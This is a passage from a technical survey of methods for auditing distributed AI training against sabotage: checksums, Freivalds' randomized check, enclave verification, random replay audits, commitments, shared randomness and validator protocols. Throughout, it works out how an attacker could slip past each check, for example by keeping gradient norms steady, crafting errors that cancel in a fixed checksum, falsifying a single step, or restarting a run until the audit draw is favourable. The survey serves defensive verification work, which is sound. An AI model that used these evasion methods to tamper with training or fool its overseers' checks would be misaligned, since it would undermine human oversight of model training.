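In production, AEGIS lowered performance by only 0.86%, partly because it ran checksums on a random sample of operations. Running every checksum slowed training by an average of 1.61% with row sums alone and 2.35% with both row and column sums. Sampling may also help explain why fingerprints caught more incidents than checksums did.

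### An attacker who knows the tests

The case for recomputing only what looks wrong is strong for hardware faults. ByteDance lost less than 1% of performance and found corruption that would mostly have gone unnoticed. But a saboteur can read the published tests and choose errors that pass them.

An attacker can easily avoid the alarm of Altenbernd and colleagues by keeping the gradient norm no larger than in the previous step. Δ*G* is then zero and the threshold becomes infinite, so the attacker can change the gradient's direction as much as they like.

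TrainSDC's guard raises an alarm only if the largest deviation is at least 1.5 times the second largest. This rule suits a single faulty machine, but two compromised workers can produce equally large deviations without setting off an alarm. The scaling in the backward pass doesn't help against an attacker who can write any number into a gradient, because that attacker doesn't depend on bit flips.

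Sabotage that causes no visible anomaly will not trigger SDCHunter. If an unrelated anomaly triggers a replay, the attacker can compute honestly during it, and the two halves of the cluster will produce matching results. Comparing the replay with the parameters recorded during the original run would reveal the sabotage, but not which machine was responsible.

An attacker who controls the GPU can falsify AEGIS's fingerprints, just as they can falsify SpareTrain's second runs. AEGIS's replays appear to be no safer, because it recomputes suspicious results on the same machine.

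The chance of catching a saboteur therefore cannot be estimated from AEGIS's eight out of eight, SDCHunter's 91%, Khosla's 76%, the detection rates of TrainSDC's guard, or the recovery of the loss in the tests by Altenbernd and colleagues. These checks would still catch a careless attacker, and a careful one would have to avoid the cruder kinds of damage.

### A checksum the attacker cannot predict

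A fixed checksum can miss even very large errors. Suppose the attacker swaps the two columns of the product in the earlier example:

```
correct = [ 5  6 ]    false = [ 6  5 ]    error = [  1  -1 ]
          [ 7  6 ]            [ 6  7 ]            [ -1   1 ]
```

The rows of the false product still sum to 11 and 13, so it passes. Any error whose rows each sum to zero also passes. The attacker could add 1,000 to one number and subtract 1,000 from its neighbour, and a more precise checksum still wouldn't catch it. Checking the columns as well doesn't catch the swap, because the columns of the error also sum to zero. AEGIS's attention test has a similar gap, since an attacker can move any amount from one row of *dV* to another within the same column.

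In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed replacing the column of ones with a random column *r*, in which each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The checker compares *Cr* with *A*(*Br*), where *C* is the product the worker reports. For the swapped columns, the two results differ by *r*₁ − *r*₂ in the first row and *r*₂ − *r*₁ in the second. The false product passes only if *r*₁ = *r*₂, which happens half the time.

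A false product passes this check with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let *D* = *C* − *AB* be the error, and let *d* be any nonzero entry of *D*, in column *j*. Suppose the checker has drawn every entry of *r* except *r*ⱼ. In the row that contains *d*, the two sides of the comparison then differ by *s* + *d* × *r*ⱼ, where *s* does not depend on *r*ⱼ. This difference can be zero for at most one of the two equally likely values of *r*ⱼ, 0 and 1, which gives the bound of 1/2. With *k* independent random columns, the probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ, less than one in a million for *k* = 20.

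Each random column requires three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3*n*² individual multiplications. Repeating the product by the ordinary method takes *n*³. For *n* = 4,096, the counts are about 50 million and 69 billion, so checking with 20 random columns takes about 1.5% of the arithmetic. GPUs are less efficient at multiplying a matrix by so few columns, so the time saved would be smaller.

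The bound holds only if the worker hands over *C* before learning *r*. A worker who knows *r* in advance can construct an error that cancels out, as with the column of ones. The checker therefore has to keep *r* secret and draw a new one for each check.

Rounding weakens this check too, because the checker again has to allow some difference. Ji and colleagues analyse a version in which the entries of *r* come from a normal distribution. Let ε be the tolerance and σ the size of the largest row of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A false product then passes with probability at most

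2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 100 times the tolerance, this is 0.8%. If σ equals the tolerance, it is 68%, and if σ is a tenth of the tolerance, the bound is practically 100% and offers no protection.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) applies Freivalds' check to floating-point arithmetic and bases the tolerance on the largest difference measured in correct runs. With eight random columns, the probability of missing an error is at most 0.39%. More columns lower this probability for errors well above the tolerance, but they don't help catch errors too small to exceed it. An attacker can therefore still make small errors under a secret random check, whereas a fixed checksum misses errors of any size that cancel out.

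### Freivalds' check inside a trusted enclave

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) uses Freivalds' check to verify training on a GPU that an attacker controls. It relies on a *trusted enclave*, a protected area of the main processor that the attacker cannot read or alter, even with full control of the operating system.

The enclave selects each batch and supplies the random numbers that training needs. The GPU computes the gradients and returns them to the enclave, which limits them to a narrow range so that no single step can change the model much, then updates the parameters. The enclave also selects random steps to verify, saves the GPU's matrix products from those steps, and checks them later while the GPU continues training. The GPU delivers its results before the check and never has access to the random columns, as Freivalds' bound requires.

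Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested the method on image-recognition networks. Verification with Freivalds' check was about 2.2 times as fast as repeating the matrix products inside the enclave for VGG networks, and 1.2 times as fast for ResNets. The speedup is far smaller than the gap between *n*² and *n*³ might suggest, presumably because the enclave still has to do the rest of each step's arithmetic.

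They put the probability of accepting a false result below 1/|*S*|ᵐᵏ, where *m* is the number of matrix products in the step, *k* is the number of repetitions and |*S*| is the number of values each random entry can take. This formula assumes exact arithmetic in a finite field, whereas ordinary training rounds its results. The bound is also too low if the attacker falsifies only one product and computes the others honestly, because only the checks on that product can expose the attacker. The bound then becomes 1/|*S*|ᵏ, which is still very small if |*S*| is large.

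Even with the faster check, the enclave is too slow to verify every step of a large training job. GOAT therefore verifies a random sample of steps and relies on the attacker not knowing which ones.

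## The case for replaying a random sample of steps

A random audit selects steps regardless of their results, so an attacker cannot evade it by making a false result look normal. If a corrupted step is selected, replaying it on an honest machine exposes even the smallest alteration. The operator also chooses what share of the steps to replay. Replaying 1% of them takes about 1% more arithmetic, compared with 100% for full duplication, and gives each corrupted step a 1% chance of being checked.

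These odds hold only if the attacker cannot predict which steps will be sampled or replace a record after the sample is drawn, and if an uncompromised machine can reproduce the recorded result exactly.

### The odds of catching *k* corrupted steps

Suppose the auditor decides separately for each step whether to replay it, with probability *q*. A single corrupted step escapes with probability 1 − *q*. An attacker who corrupts *k* steps goes undetected only if all of them escape. Since the decisions are independent, this has probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The auditor therefore detects the attack with probability

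1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

At an audit rate of 1%, one corrupted step gives a 1% chance of detection, 69 give 50%, 230 give 90% and 459 give 99%. In general, a detection probability of *P* takes ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *q*) corrupted steps, rounded up:

| Audit rate | Corrupted steps for 50% detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
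| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so an attacker who needs 459 corrupted steps faces the same 99% risk of being caught whether the run lasts 100,000 steps or a million. Spreading the corrupted steps over a longer run doesn't help.

If the auditor replays each step with probability *q*, it catches an attacker who keeps corrupting steps after an average of 1/*q* corrupted steps. Let *E* be the average number of corrupted steps up to and including the first one the auditor replays. The first corrupted step counts as one, and with probability 1 − *q* the auditor skips it, leaving an average of *E* more. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*q*. At an audit rate of 1%, the average is 100 corrupted steps. The auditor catches half of these attackers by the 69th corrupted step, but one in 20 is still undetected after 298.

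Random audits are weak against an attacker who needs only one step. At a 1% audit rate, this attacker succeeds 99 times out of 100. To have an even chance of catching a single corrupted step, the auditor must replay half the run, which lowers throughput by a third if the machines have no idle time.

### Corrupted shares and corrupted counts

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues derive a similar bound for GOAT, but start from the share of steps that the attacker corrupts. Call this share *c*, and let *B* be the number of steps in the run. Each replayed step exposes the attacker with probability *c*, so *n* replayed steps all miss with probability (1 − *c*)ⁿ. To detect the attack with probability *P*, the audit rate has to exceed

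(1/*B*) × (ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *c*) − 1)

The −1 allows for rounding to a whole number of steps. If the attacker corrupts 0.5% of the steps and the auditor wants 99.99% certainty, about 1,840 replays are enough for a run of any length. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues say this is less than 1% of the steps for large datasets such as ImageNet, a standard image collection. In a language-model run of 100,000 steps, 1,840 replays would be 1.8% of the steps.

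Measuring an attack by the share of steps it corrupts, rather than the number, can make an audit look stronger than it is. In another of their examples, an attacker corrupts five steps in every 100,000, and an audit rate of about 10% has a more than 99.9% chance of detecting this. By their formula, that requires a run of about 1.4 million steps, of which the attacker corrupts about 69. If the run has only 100,000 steps and the attacker corrupts exactly five, the same audit rate gives a 41% chance of detection. Reaching 99.9% would require replaying 75% of the run.

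### Samples of a fixed size

The auditor can also fix the number of replays in advance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* gives an example in which the attacker corrupts 100 of 1,000 blocks of work and the client checks ten. The first check misses with probability 900/1,000, the second with 899/999, and so on down to 891/991. Multiplying these gives a 35% chance that all ten miss, so the chance of detection is about 65%. Replaying each block independently with a 1% probability would give 63%. The number of replays would then vary around ten, and having fewer lowers the chance of detection by more than having extra raises it.

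The detection probability usually differs little between sampling a fixed number of steps and selecting each step independently. For a sample of ten steps from a run of 200, *ReplayAudit* calculates detection probabilities of 5.00%, 22.83% and 40.85% for one, five and ten corrupted steps. Selecting each step independently with a 5% probability gives 5.00%, 22.62% and 40.13%.

Replaying a fixed number of steps makes the audit's compute use predictable, but it is risky while training is still running, because an attacker who can count the replays knows when the auditor has none left. Deciding independently for each step whether to replay it avoids this problem, since the attacker can't use past replays to predict later ones.

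### AFTUNE and the cost of keeping records

AFTUNE replays its sample inside a trusted enclave. A whole large model doesn't fit in the enclave, so AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers for a few consecutive steps. During training, the provider stores the data that enter and leave each block and sends fingerprints of those data to the client. When the client later selects a block, the enclave checks the stored data against the fingerprints, repeats the block's calculations and checks that the results match the stored outputs within a tolerance.

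The provider has to keep these records for every block, however few the client checks. For the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, recording blocks of two layers and four steps added 28% to the training time and took 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 training examples. Larger blocks, of four layers and 16 steps, reduced these figures to 11% and 179 gigabytes, but checking one block in the enclave then took 122 seconds instead of 30.

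Recording can take far less time when there is less to record. *ReplayAudit* tests LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Fingerprinting the training state added at most 0.74% to the time per step, and committing and saving it added at most another 0.20%. The arithmetic routines that made exact replay possible added much more time. A full pre-training run changes every parameter, so AFTUNE's figures are probably the better guide to its recording overhead.

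Smaller blocks can improve detection at the same sampling rate, because an attack then touches more of them. If an attacker alters a fifth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, at a single step, the attack affects at least two four-layer blocks or at least four two-layer blocks. Replaying 30% of the blocks detects it with a probability of 51% with four-layer blocks and 76% with two-layer blocks. But an attacker who knows the block boundaries will alter as few blocks as possible. If altering a tenth of the parameters is enough, the attack fits into a single four-layer block, and the client has to replay half of all blocks for a 50% chance of finding it.

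### Whole steps, single shares and intervals

Suppose an operator with 1,000 workers has enough compute to repeat a fraction *q* = 1% of the run's arithmetic. The auditor can replay 1% of the steps in full, or replay individual worker-steps, each chosen independently with probability *q*. If an attacker corrupts *w* workers in one step, full replays catch this with probability *q*, and separate draws catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ʷ.

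| Workers corrupted in one step | Replaying 1% of whole steps | Replaying 1% of worker-steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |

Spreading the audit budget across workers never lowers the odds of catching an attacker. It raises them sharply if the attacker needs many workers at once, but doesn't change them if the attacker has only one.

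Replaying worker-steps checks the gradients but not the averaging or the optimizer, so it cannot catch an attacker who alters the update after the workers have sent correct gradients. The auditor has to verify the update separately, which takes little arithmetic but requires data from all the workers.

The auditor also needs the exact parameters from the start of the step. If the nearest checkpoint is 50 steps older, the auditor must first redo those 50 steps for all 1,000 workers, which eliminates the saving from sampling. The "shadow" workers that Ma and colleagues suggest would avoid this, since they could receive every update along with the regular workers. Ten shadow workers for 1,000 regular workers would give an audit rate of 1%. If 100 workers sent false gradients in the same step, the chance of catching at least one would be 65%, as in the AFTUNE example.

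For audits after training, the natural unit to sample is the interval between two checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to its records, a public source of randomness then selects a fixed share of the intervals, and a committee replays them. The committee does not have to replay unselected steps to reach a selected one, but corrupted steps in the same interval are either all replayed or all missed. If checkpoints are 100 steps apart and the auditor replays 1% of the intervals, an attacker who corrupts 69 steps within one interval has a 1% chance of being caught, compared with 50% if the auditor sampled 1% of steps individually. In the detection formula, *k* must therefore count corrupted intervals rather than corrupted steps.

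*ReplayAudit* draws individual steps but replays each one from the preceding checkpoint. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the run lasted 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. The provider falsified two records and skipped one update, and the auditor drew ten steps at random. The eighth replay exposed a false record at step 35, where the provider had reported that the parameters did not change. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps, because each replay also covered the steps since the preceding checkpoint. The audit took 145 seconds, against 363 seconds for the training, which is far more than an operator who planned to replay ten steps out of 100 would have expected.

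Replaying from a checkpoint to reach a drawn step also covers the steps in between. In a run of 200 steps with checkpoints every five steps and five skipped updates, ten uniformly drawn steps had a 23% chance of including a corrupted step, but the chance that at least one replay would pass through a corrupted step was 55%. Those ten draws require about 30 steps of replay. Drawing 30 single steps would give a 56% chance, if the auditor could start from any step. The audit rate that matters for both compute and detection is therefore the share of steps replayed, which can be several times the share drawn.

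### Favouring suspicious steps

An auditor might hope to do better by drawing suspicious steps more often. *ReplayAudit* ranks the steps by how much the loss changed and how far the parameters moved, and takes most of the sample from the top 15%. Tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared this with uniform sampling, using enough draws in each case for a 90% chance of selecting a corrupted step:

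| Corruption in a run of 100 steps | Uniform draws needed | Weighted draws needed | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates reached the top 15%, so weighting made that audit slower. The researchers also knew which steps were corrupted when they set the number of draws, and a real auditor would not know this.

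Uniform sampling is the safest choice against an attacker who knows the sampling rule. If the auditor replays an average of *s* out of *N* steps, the steps' selection probabilities add up to *s*, so raising some above *s*/*N* pushes others below it, and the attacker can corrupt those steps. In the 7-billion-parameter test, the auditor took eight of the ten steps from the 15 most unusual ones and two from the other 92. A corrupted step outside the top 15 had a 2% chance of selection, compared with 10% under uniform sampling.

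Weighting the sample makes more sense when an attack can occur only in certain places. A provider who swaps training examples has to do so in the blocks that read the data. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See*, concentrating checks on those blocks would give a 98% chance of detecting the replacement of a tenth of the examples, compared with 36% for a random sample of twice as many blocks from the whole run. But a client who checks only the input blocks would miss changes to the gradients elsewhere.

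### Spot checks on volunteers' computers

Volunteer computing used random audits before anyone applied them to AI training. Projects such as SETI@home distribute calculations to strangers' computers, some of which may send false results. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a system that checks results with probability *q*. When a check catches a false result, the system bans the volunteer who sent it, discards all of that volunteer's results and has others redo them. The calculation takes 1/(1 − *q*) times as long, which is 11% longer for *q* = 10%, whereas voting on every result takes at least twice as long. The trade-off, according to *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems*, is that the error rate falls exponentially with each additional vote, but only in inverse proportion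 to the amount of work under spot-checking.

Sarmenta bounds the share of false results that survive at roughly

1/(*qne*) × φ/(1 − φ)

where *n* is the number of tasks per volunteer, φ is the share of saboteurs and *e* is about 2.718. With *q* = 10%, 50 tasks each and 5% saboteurs, this comes to 0.4%.

The bound reflects a tradeoff for the saboteur, since falsifying more results raises the chance of being caught, and one failed check undoes all the errors. If they falsify a share *s* of their tasks, they escape detection with a probability of about *e*^(−*qsn*), so the expected share of surviving errors is *s* × *e*^(−*qsn*). This is largest when *s* = 1/(*qn*), so the most damaging saboteur falsifies about 1/*q* results and has a 37% chance of escaping detection. Falsifying more would do less harm on average.

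The volunteers' tasks are independent, so the system can redo one person's work and keep the rest. Damage is harder to undo in training because every step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Removing one false gradient from step 10,000 means repeating every later step on all the workers.

### Gupta and Vaidya's randomized scheme

Gupta and Vaidya apply random checks to distributed training. By default, each piece of data goes to one worker, as in an unprotected run. Before each update, the master checks the gradients with probability *q*. If it checks, it uses their deterministic scheme for up to *f* saboteurs, which collects *f* + 1 copies of each gradient and *f* more if those copies disagree. Otherwise, it accepts the gradients as sent.

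An unchecked step has an efficiency of 1, and a checked step has an efficiency of at least 1/(2*f* + 1). The expected efficiency is therefore at least

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 1/(2*f* + 1) = 1 − *q* × 2*f*/(2*f* + 1)

For *q* = 1%, this is 99.1% with three saboteurs and 99.0% with ten. The master can bring it as close to 100% as needed by lowering *q*.

This average understates the extra computation, because it gives a step with 21 times the usual arithmetic the same weight as an ordinary one. Measured by total arithmetic, the compute overhead is up to 2*fq*, or 6% for three saboteurs and 20% for ten. Checks that find nothing need only *f* extra copies, which halves these figures. Gupta and Vaidya also suggest that the master could recompute the gradients itself. One trustworthy copy is then enough, and the overhead falls to *q* for any number of saboteurs.

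If a compromised worker falsifies its gradient in each step with probability at least *p*, independently of the master's draw, each step exposes it with probability at least *qp*. The probability that it is still unidentified after *t* steps is therefore at most (1 − *qp*)ᵗ. With *q* and *p* both at 1%, this bound is 37% after 10,000 steps and 0.005% after 100,000. If *p* is only 0.1%, the bound is still 37% after 100,000 steps.

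The bound approaches zero as the run gets longer, but only because the worker never stops falsifying gradients. A worker who falsifies 20 gradients and then behaves honestly has an 82% chance of never being identified, however long training continues.

### Adjusting the audit rate to the loss

Checking less often lets more false gradients into the model. If *f* unidentified saboteurs each act with probability *p*, the probability of a false update in a given step is

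(1 − (1 − *p*)ᶠ) × (1 − *q*)

Gupta and Vaidya propose choosing *q* anew at each step to balance this probability against the lost efficiency. The master minimises a weighted sum of their squares, with weight λ = 1 − *e*^(−loss) on false updates and 1 − λ on lost efficiency. The rate that minimises this sum is

*q* = λ*b*² / ((1 − λ)*a*² + λ*b*²)

where *a* = 2*f*/(2*f* + 1) and *b* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᶠ. A high loss leads to frequent checks, and the checks become rarer as the model improves.

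For a language model, this rule leaves the later part of training almost unprotected. A model that chooses at random among 60,000 tokens has a loss of about 11. With three saboteurs who each act in 1% of steps, the rule then sets an audit rate of 99%. Once the loss has fallen to 2, the rate is 0.8%. If the saboteurs act in only 0.1% of steps, the rate at that loss is 0.008%, so the rule audits less often when attacks are rarer. The master also has to know *p*, which the attacker chooses. A constant audit rate is safer, because an attacker can wait for the loss to fall.

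### Whether eventual identification is enough

Gupta and Vaidya accept that some false gradients will enter the model. They argue that these do no lasting harm because, once the saboteurs are gone or have stopped, training converges from the damaged parameters as it would from any other starting point.

This holds for a problem with a single best solution and unlimited time. A neural network has many minima, and Gupta and Vaidya's guarantee covers convergence to some minimum, not to the one that honest training would have reached. A model with a hidden backdoor can do as well on ordinary data as a clean one. A real run also ends after a fixed number of steps, usually at a low learning rate, so later training can do little to correct a late alteration and nothing to correct one made in the last step.

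The backdoor experiments of Asvadishirehjini and colleagues give the argument some support. Their simulated attacker trained an image classifier on altered pictures until a visual trigger worked, returned to honest training, and resumed the attack if the backdoor faded too much. Backdoors planted early often faded, and the attacker needed more corrupted steps to renew them. But early backdoors lasted much longer on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. On the two harder datasets, the attack worked best once the model already had a fairly low loss. GOAT's limit on the gradients also made the attack harder in these tests.

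Further honest training may repair some sabotage, but the attacker chooses the timing and can test in advance which damage lasts. After a mismatch, the operator should roll back the run as well as expel the worker. At an audit rate of 1%, a persistent attacker will on average have corrupted 99 earlier steps by then, and the only sure way to remove their effects is to return to a checkpoint from before the first of them.

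## Whether the attacker can predict or influence the draw

The odds in the previous section hold only if the attacker decides whether to cheat before finding out which steps the auditor will replay. An attacker who learns the draw first can compute honestly in those steps and cheat in the others, so even auditing 50% of the steps would catch nothing.

### Committing before the draw

The main safeguard is a *commitment*. The worker runs its result through a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Finding a second result with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the worker can't swap the result later. A sound audit of one worker-step has this order:

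1. The auditor records the inputs: the starting parameters, the batch, the random seed and the code.
2. The worker computes its gradient and commits to it.
3. A random draw decides whether to replay this worker-step.
4. If so, an honest machine repeats the computation from the recorded inputs.
5. The auditor compares the fingerprint of the new gradient with the committed one.

If the scheduler draws the steps to audit before they run, for example by preparing a list every morning, a worker that sees the list can send true gradients in the listed steps and false ones in the rest.

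If the draw comes after the computation but before the commitment, the worker can send the other workers a false gradient and compute the true one only when the auditor asks for it. At an audit rate of 1%, this adds about 1% to the worker's arithmetic. The commitment therefore has to cover the gradient that the other workers use, and they have to check the gradient they receive against the commitment.

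Recording the inputs too late is also a mistake, because a worker could compute its gradient from a batch chosen for its harmful effect and, if selected for audit, present that batch as the assigned one, and the replay would match. Even if the inputs are recorded in time, a replay cannot show whether they are harmful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial replays as an open research problem.

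### Where the random number comes from

An operator with a trusted machine can draw the numbers there and keep them secret until it has received the commitments. If a client and a provider distrust each other, neither should control the draw. In *ReplayAudit*'s protocol, the provider registers the sampling rule before training and seals its records afterwards. The auditor then takes the next number published by drand, a public randomness service, and hashes it with the last fingerprint in the provider's chain of records to get the seed for the draw. *OVIG* derives its seed in a similar way. *ReplayAudit*'s prototype, however, drew its random numbers locally.

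Without the outside number, the provider could search for a favourable draw. Suppose the seed depended only on the records, and the provider had corrupted 459 steps at an audit rate of 1%. A single draw would have a 1% chance of missing them all. But the provider could change a meaningless detail in a record, such as the random padding that goes into each fingerprint, then compute the new seed and check the new draw. It would need about 100 attempts on average, and each takes only a little hashing.

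The draw can also take place during training. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer commit to its checkpoints after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The draw then uses randomness that did not exist when the trainer committed, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The trainer keeps only the selected segments, which reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Early draws also reveal sabotage sooner, but attackers learn the outcome while there is still time to restart the run.

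### Letting the workers draw together

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed an audit for groups that train a model together over the Internet and have no trusted machine. They assume that fewer than half of the workers are malicious and that every worker has the full training data.

The workers produce each random number jointly, using a generalisation of a 1983 protocol by Manuel Blum for tossing a coin by telephone. Each worker picks a random string of bits and broadcasts a commitment to it. Once all the commitments have arrived, the workers reveal their strings and combine them into one, in which each bit is 1 if an odd number of workers had a 1 in that position. A single honest worker is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit to their strings before seeing that worker's.

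The last worker to reveal its string can still influence the draw, because it can work out the result first and, if the result is unfavourable, force a new draw by refusing to reveal. Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol bans any worker that does this. The attackers therefore lose a worker for each new draw they force, which is about what they would lose by failing a check.

In each training step, the previous random number determines each worker's batch, so no worker can choose its own. The workers compute their gradients, cut them into slices and broadcast a hash of every slice. Each worker then collects one slice from all the others, averages it and returns the result. The workers then draw a new random number, which selects *m* validators and *m* targets. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of contributing one of its own to the next step.

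Validators may lie too. When one worker accuses another, all the others recompute the disputed gradient. They ban the sender if the gradient was false and the accuser if it was correct. Sometimes only one worker can see the misbehaviour, for example when it receives data that do not match the broadcast hash. That worker can have the offender removed without proof, but must leave as well. Attackers gain nothing by abusing this rule. If one of 7 attackers among 16 workers uses it against an honest worker, 6 attackers remain among 14 workers, and their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

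To limit the harm before a ban, the workers replace the ordinary average with *CenteredClip*, which caps each gradient's distance from the average at τ. If *b* of the *n* workers are malicious, they can shift the result by at most τ*b*/*n* in one step. The worker that averages a slice could also return a false average. To prevent this, the workers commit to their averages before a random direction is known, then use that direction to test them, much as Freivalds' check tests a matrix product.

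### The chance of an honest check

Gorbunov and colleagues choose validators and targets at random from all the workers. A given attacker is a target with probability *m*/*n*. Its validator is equally likely to be any of the other *n* − 1 workers, of whom *n* − *b* are honest. The chance that an honest validator checks this attacker in a given step is therefore

(*m*/*n*) × (*n* − *b*)/(*n* − 1)

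With 7 attackers among 16 workers, each attacker's chance of being caught in a given step is 3.75% with one validator and 7.5% with two. A worker that falsifies every gradient would last an average of 27 steps with one validator and 13 with two. If this chance stayed constant, banning all seven attackers would take an average of 68 steps with one validator and 34 with two. A worker that falsifies a single gradient has a 92.5% chance of escaping detection with two validators.

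In a larger run with few attackers, dishonest validators hardly matter. With 10 attackers among 1,000 workers and 10 validators, the chance is 0.99%, compared with 1% if every validator were honest.

### How the protocol performed

In their main experiment, Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 16 workers. Seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until they were banned. These seven never accused anyone when acting as validators. The attacks included sending gradients with their signs flipped and their values multiplied by 1,000, gradients computed from wrong labels, and gradients that were 1,000 steps old.

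With the stricter of two clipping limits, one validator was enough against every attack except "A Little Is Enough", in which the attackers coordinate on values that stay within the normal spread of honest gradients. Two validators, or 1/8 of the compute, were enough to recover from that attack. The bans usually came within 150 steps. Attackers who acted only every tenth step lasted about ten times as long but did less harm at any one time, and one validator was enough against them.

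The largest test used 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, to train the language model ALBERT-large with four validators. The formula gives each attacker a 3.3% chance per step of being checked by an honest validator. At that rate, banning all 31 would take about 120 steps on average, which is consistent with the measured 100 to 150. After about 150 steps, the loss again matched that of a run without attacks.

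The validators account for most of the overhead. When two of 16 workers are checking, the group computes 12.5% fewer gradients per step, and when four of 64 are, it computes 6.25% fewer. A full ALBERT step on 16 machines took 28.56 seconds on average. Clipping would take at most 3.3% of that time on a CPU, with 3 to 20 rounds taking 0.36 to 0.94 seconds. On a GPU, those rounds would take less than 0.1 seconds. The draw runs in the background.

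Like Gupta and Vaidya's scheme, the protocol keeps the updates that an attacker influenced before being banned, so the model may still contain a backdoor even after its accuracy and loss recover.

### A draw derived from the training records

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, apply the same order to whole training steps. Their aim is to let a trainer prove which data went into a model. A checking program runs alongside the training and writes a record of every step:

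- Before the update, it records fingerprints of the parameters, the optimizer's state and the batch.
- After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and the new optimizer state.
- It hashes these fingerprints together with the previous record and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
- If the number is at most 0.01, it repeats the update and compares the results.

Each record also contains a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a key the program uses only once, so changing an old record would break the hash chain.

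Because the draw depends on the commitments and no outside number, the search described above would normally be possible. Liu and Sharma prevent it by adding secret material to the hash and replacing that material after each use. The trainer can't compute the draw in advance as long as it can't read or alter the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own machines.

Hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow, so the program first reduces them to a *sketch*. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with few columns and hashes the much smaller product. A random matrix with *l* columns reduces each row of weights to *l* numbers. An edit to a row can leave all of these numbers unchanged only if it alters more than *l* weights, at least in exact arithmetic.

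The random matrix is public, however, so an attacker can look for edits that cancel out, as with a fixed checksum. When the program replays a step, it compares the full optimizer state, but only the sketch of the parameters and one randomly chosen parameter. An edit that cancels out in the sketch and leaves the optimizer state unchanged can therefore escape detection even if the draw selects its step. With 100 columns and 2.02 billion parameters, the guaranteed chance of detecting such an edit is 1% × 101/2.02 billion, or about one in two billion. Comparing all the parameters in every replay would restore the full 1%.

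In practice, such edits seem hard to use. Liu and Sharma tried to change how a 100-million-parameter model responds to chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same. All the edits they report were still detectable in the sketch, and those that were nearly undetectable either had little effect on the responses to the chosen texts or damaged the model's ordinary output. They tested one method of attack at one small scale, so their result is weaker evidence than a proof.

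At an audit rate of 1%, the system almost always detected substituted, added or omitted training data, at every amount that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. These changes were spread evenly over the run, and changes confined to a few steps would have been much harder to catch.

### Why replaying 1% can add 19%

Liu and Sharma report that training a model of 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long, a throughput loss of up to 16%, and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Repeating 1% of the updates adds only about 1% to the arithmetic, plus the time to fetch the saved state.

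Most of the rest comes from keeping records. Training normally overwrites the old optimizer state, but replaying a step requires it. Because the draw has to come after the update, the program must save the state at every step, although it will use only one copy in a hundred. Adam's two running averages for 2.02 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes per step in 32-bit numbers. In a breakdown for a 100-million-parameter model, the overhead consisted of copying this state out of the GPU and waiting for the program to write its records. Selecting the steps in advance would avoid most of the copying, but the attacker would then know which steps to leave alone.

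Saving the state less often helps. Liu and Sharma suggest copying it only every *N* steps and, when the draw selects a step in between, replaying from the last copy. If one copy takes a time γ, one replayed step takes ε and the audit rate is *q*, the average extra time per step is

γ/*N* + ε*q*(*N* − 1)/2

in addition to ε*q* for the selected steps themselves. This is smallest when *N* is about √(2γ/(ε*q*)). Suppose a copy takes 10% of a training step and a replay takes as long as a training step. Copying every time then adds 10%, and the replays add 1%. Copying every fifth step reduces the copying to 2% and raises the replays to 3%, so the total falls from 11% to 5%.

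Auditing gradients requires even less recording. Gorbunov's validators need the target's batch and the parameters from the start of the step, but not the optimizer state, and every worker already has those parameters. Auditing single workers in a data-parallel run should therefore come closer to its nominal 1% than auditing complete updates, although nobody has measured this in a large run.

### Restarting until the draw is favourable

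An attacker who can abandon a run after an unfavourable draw and start again will eventually get a favourable one. A run with *k* corrupted steps passes with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the attacker needs (1 − *q*)⁻ᵏ runs on average. At an audit rate of 1%, this gives:

| Corrupted steps | Chance that one run passes | Average number of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 69 | 50% | 2 |
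| 230 | 9.9% | 10 |
| 459 | 1% | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 23,000 |

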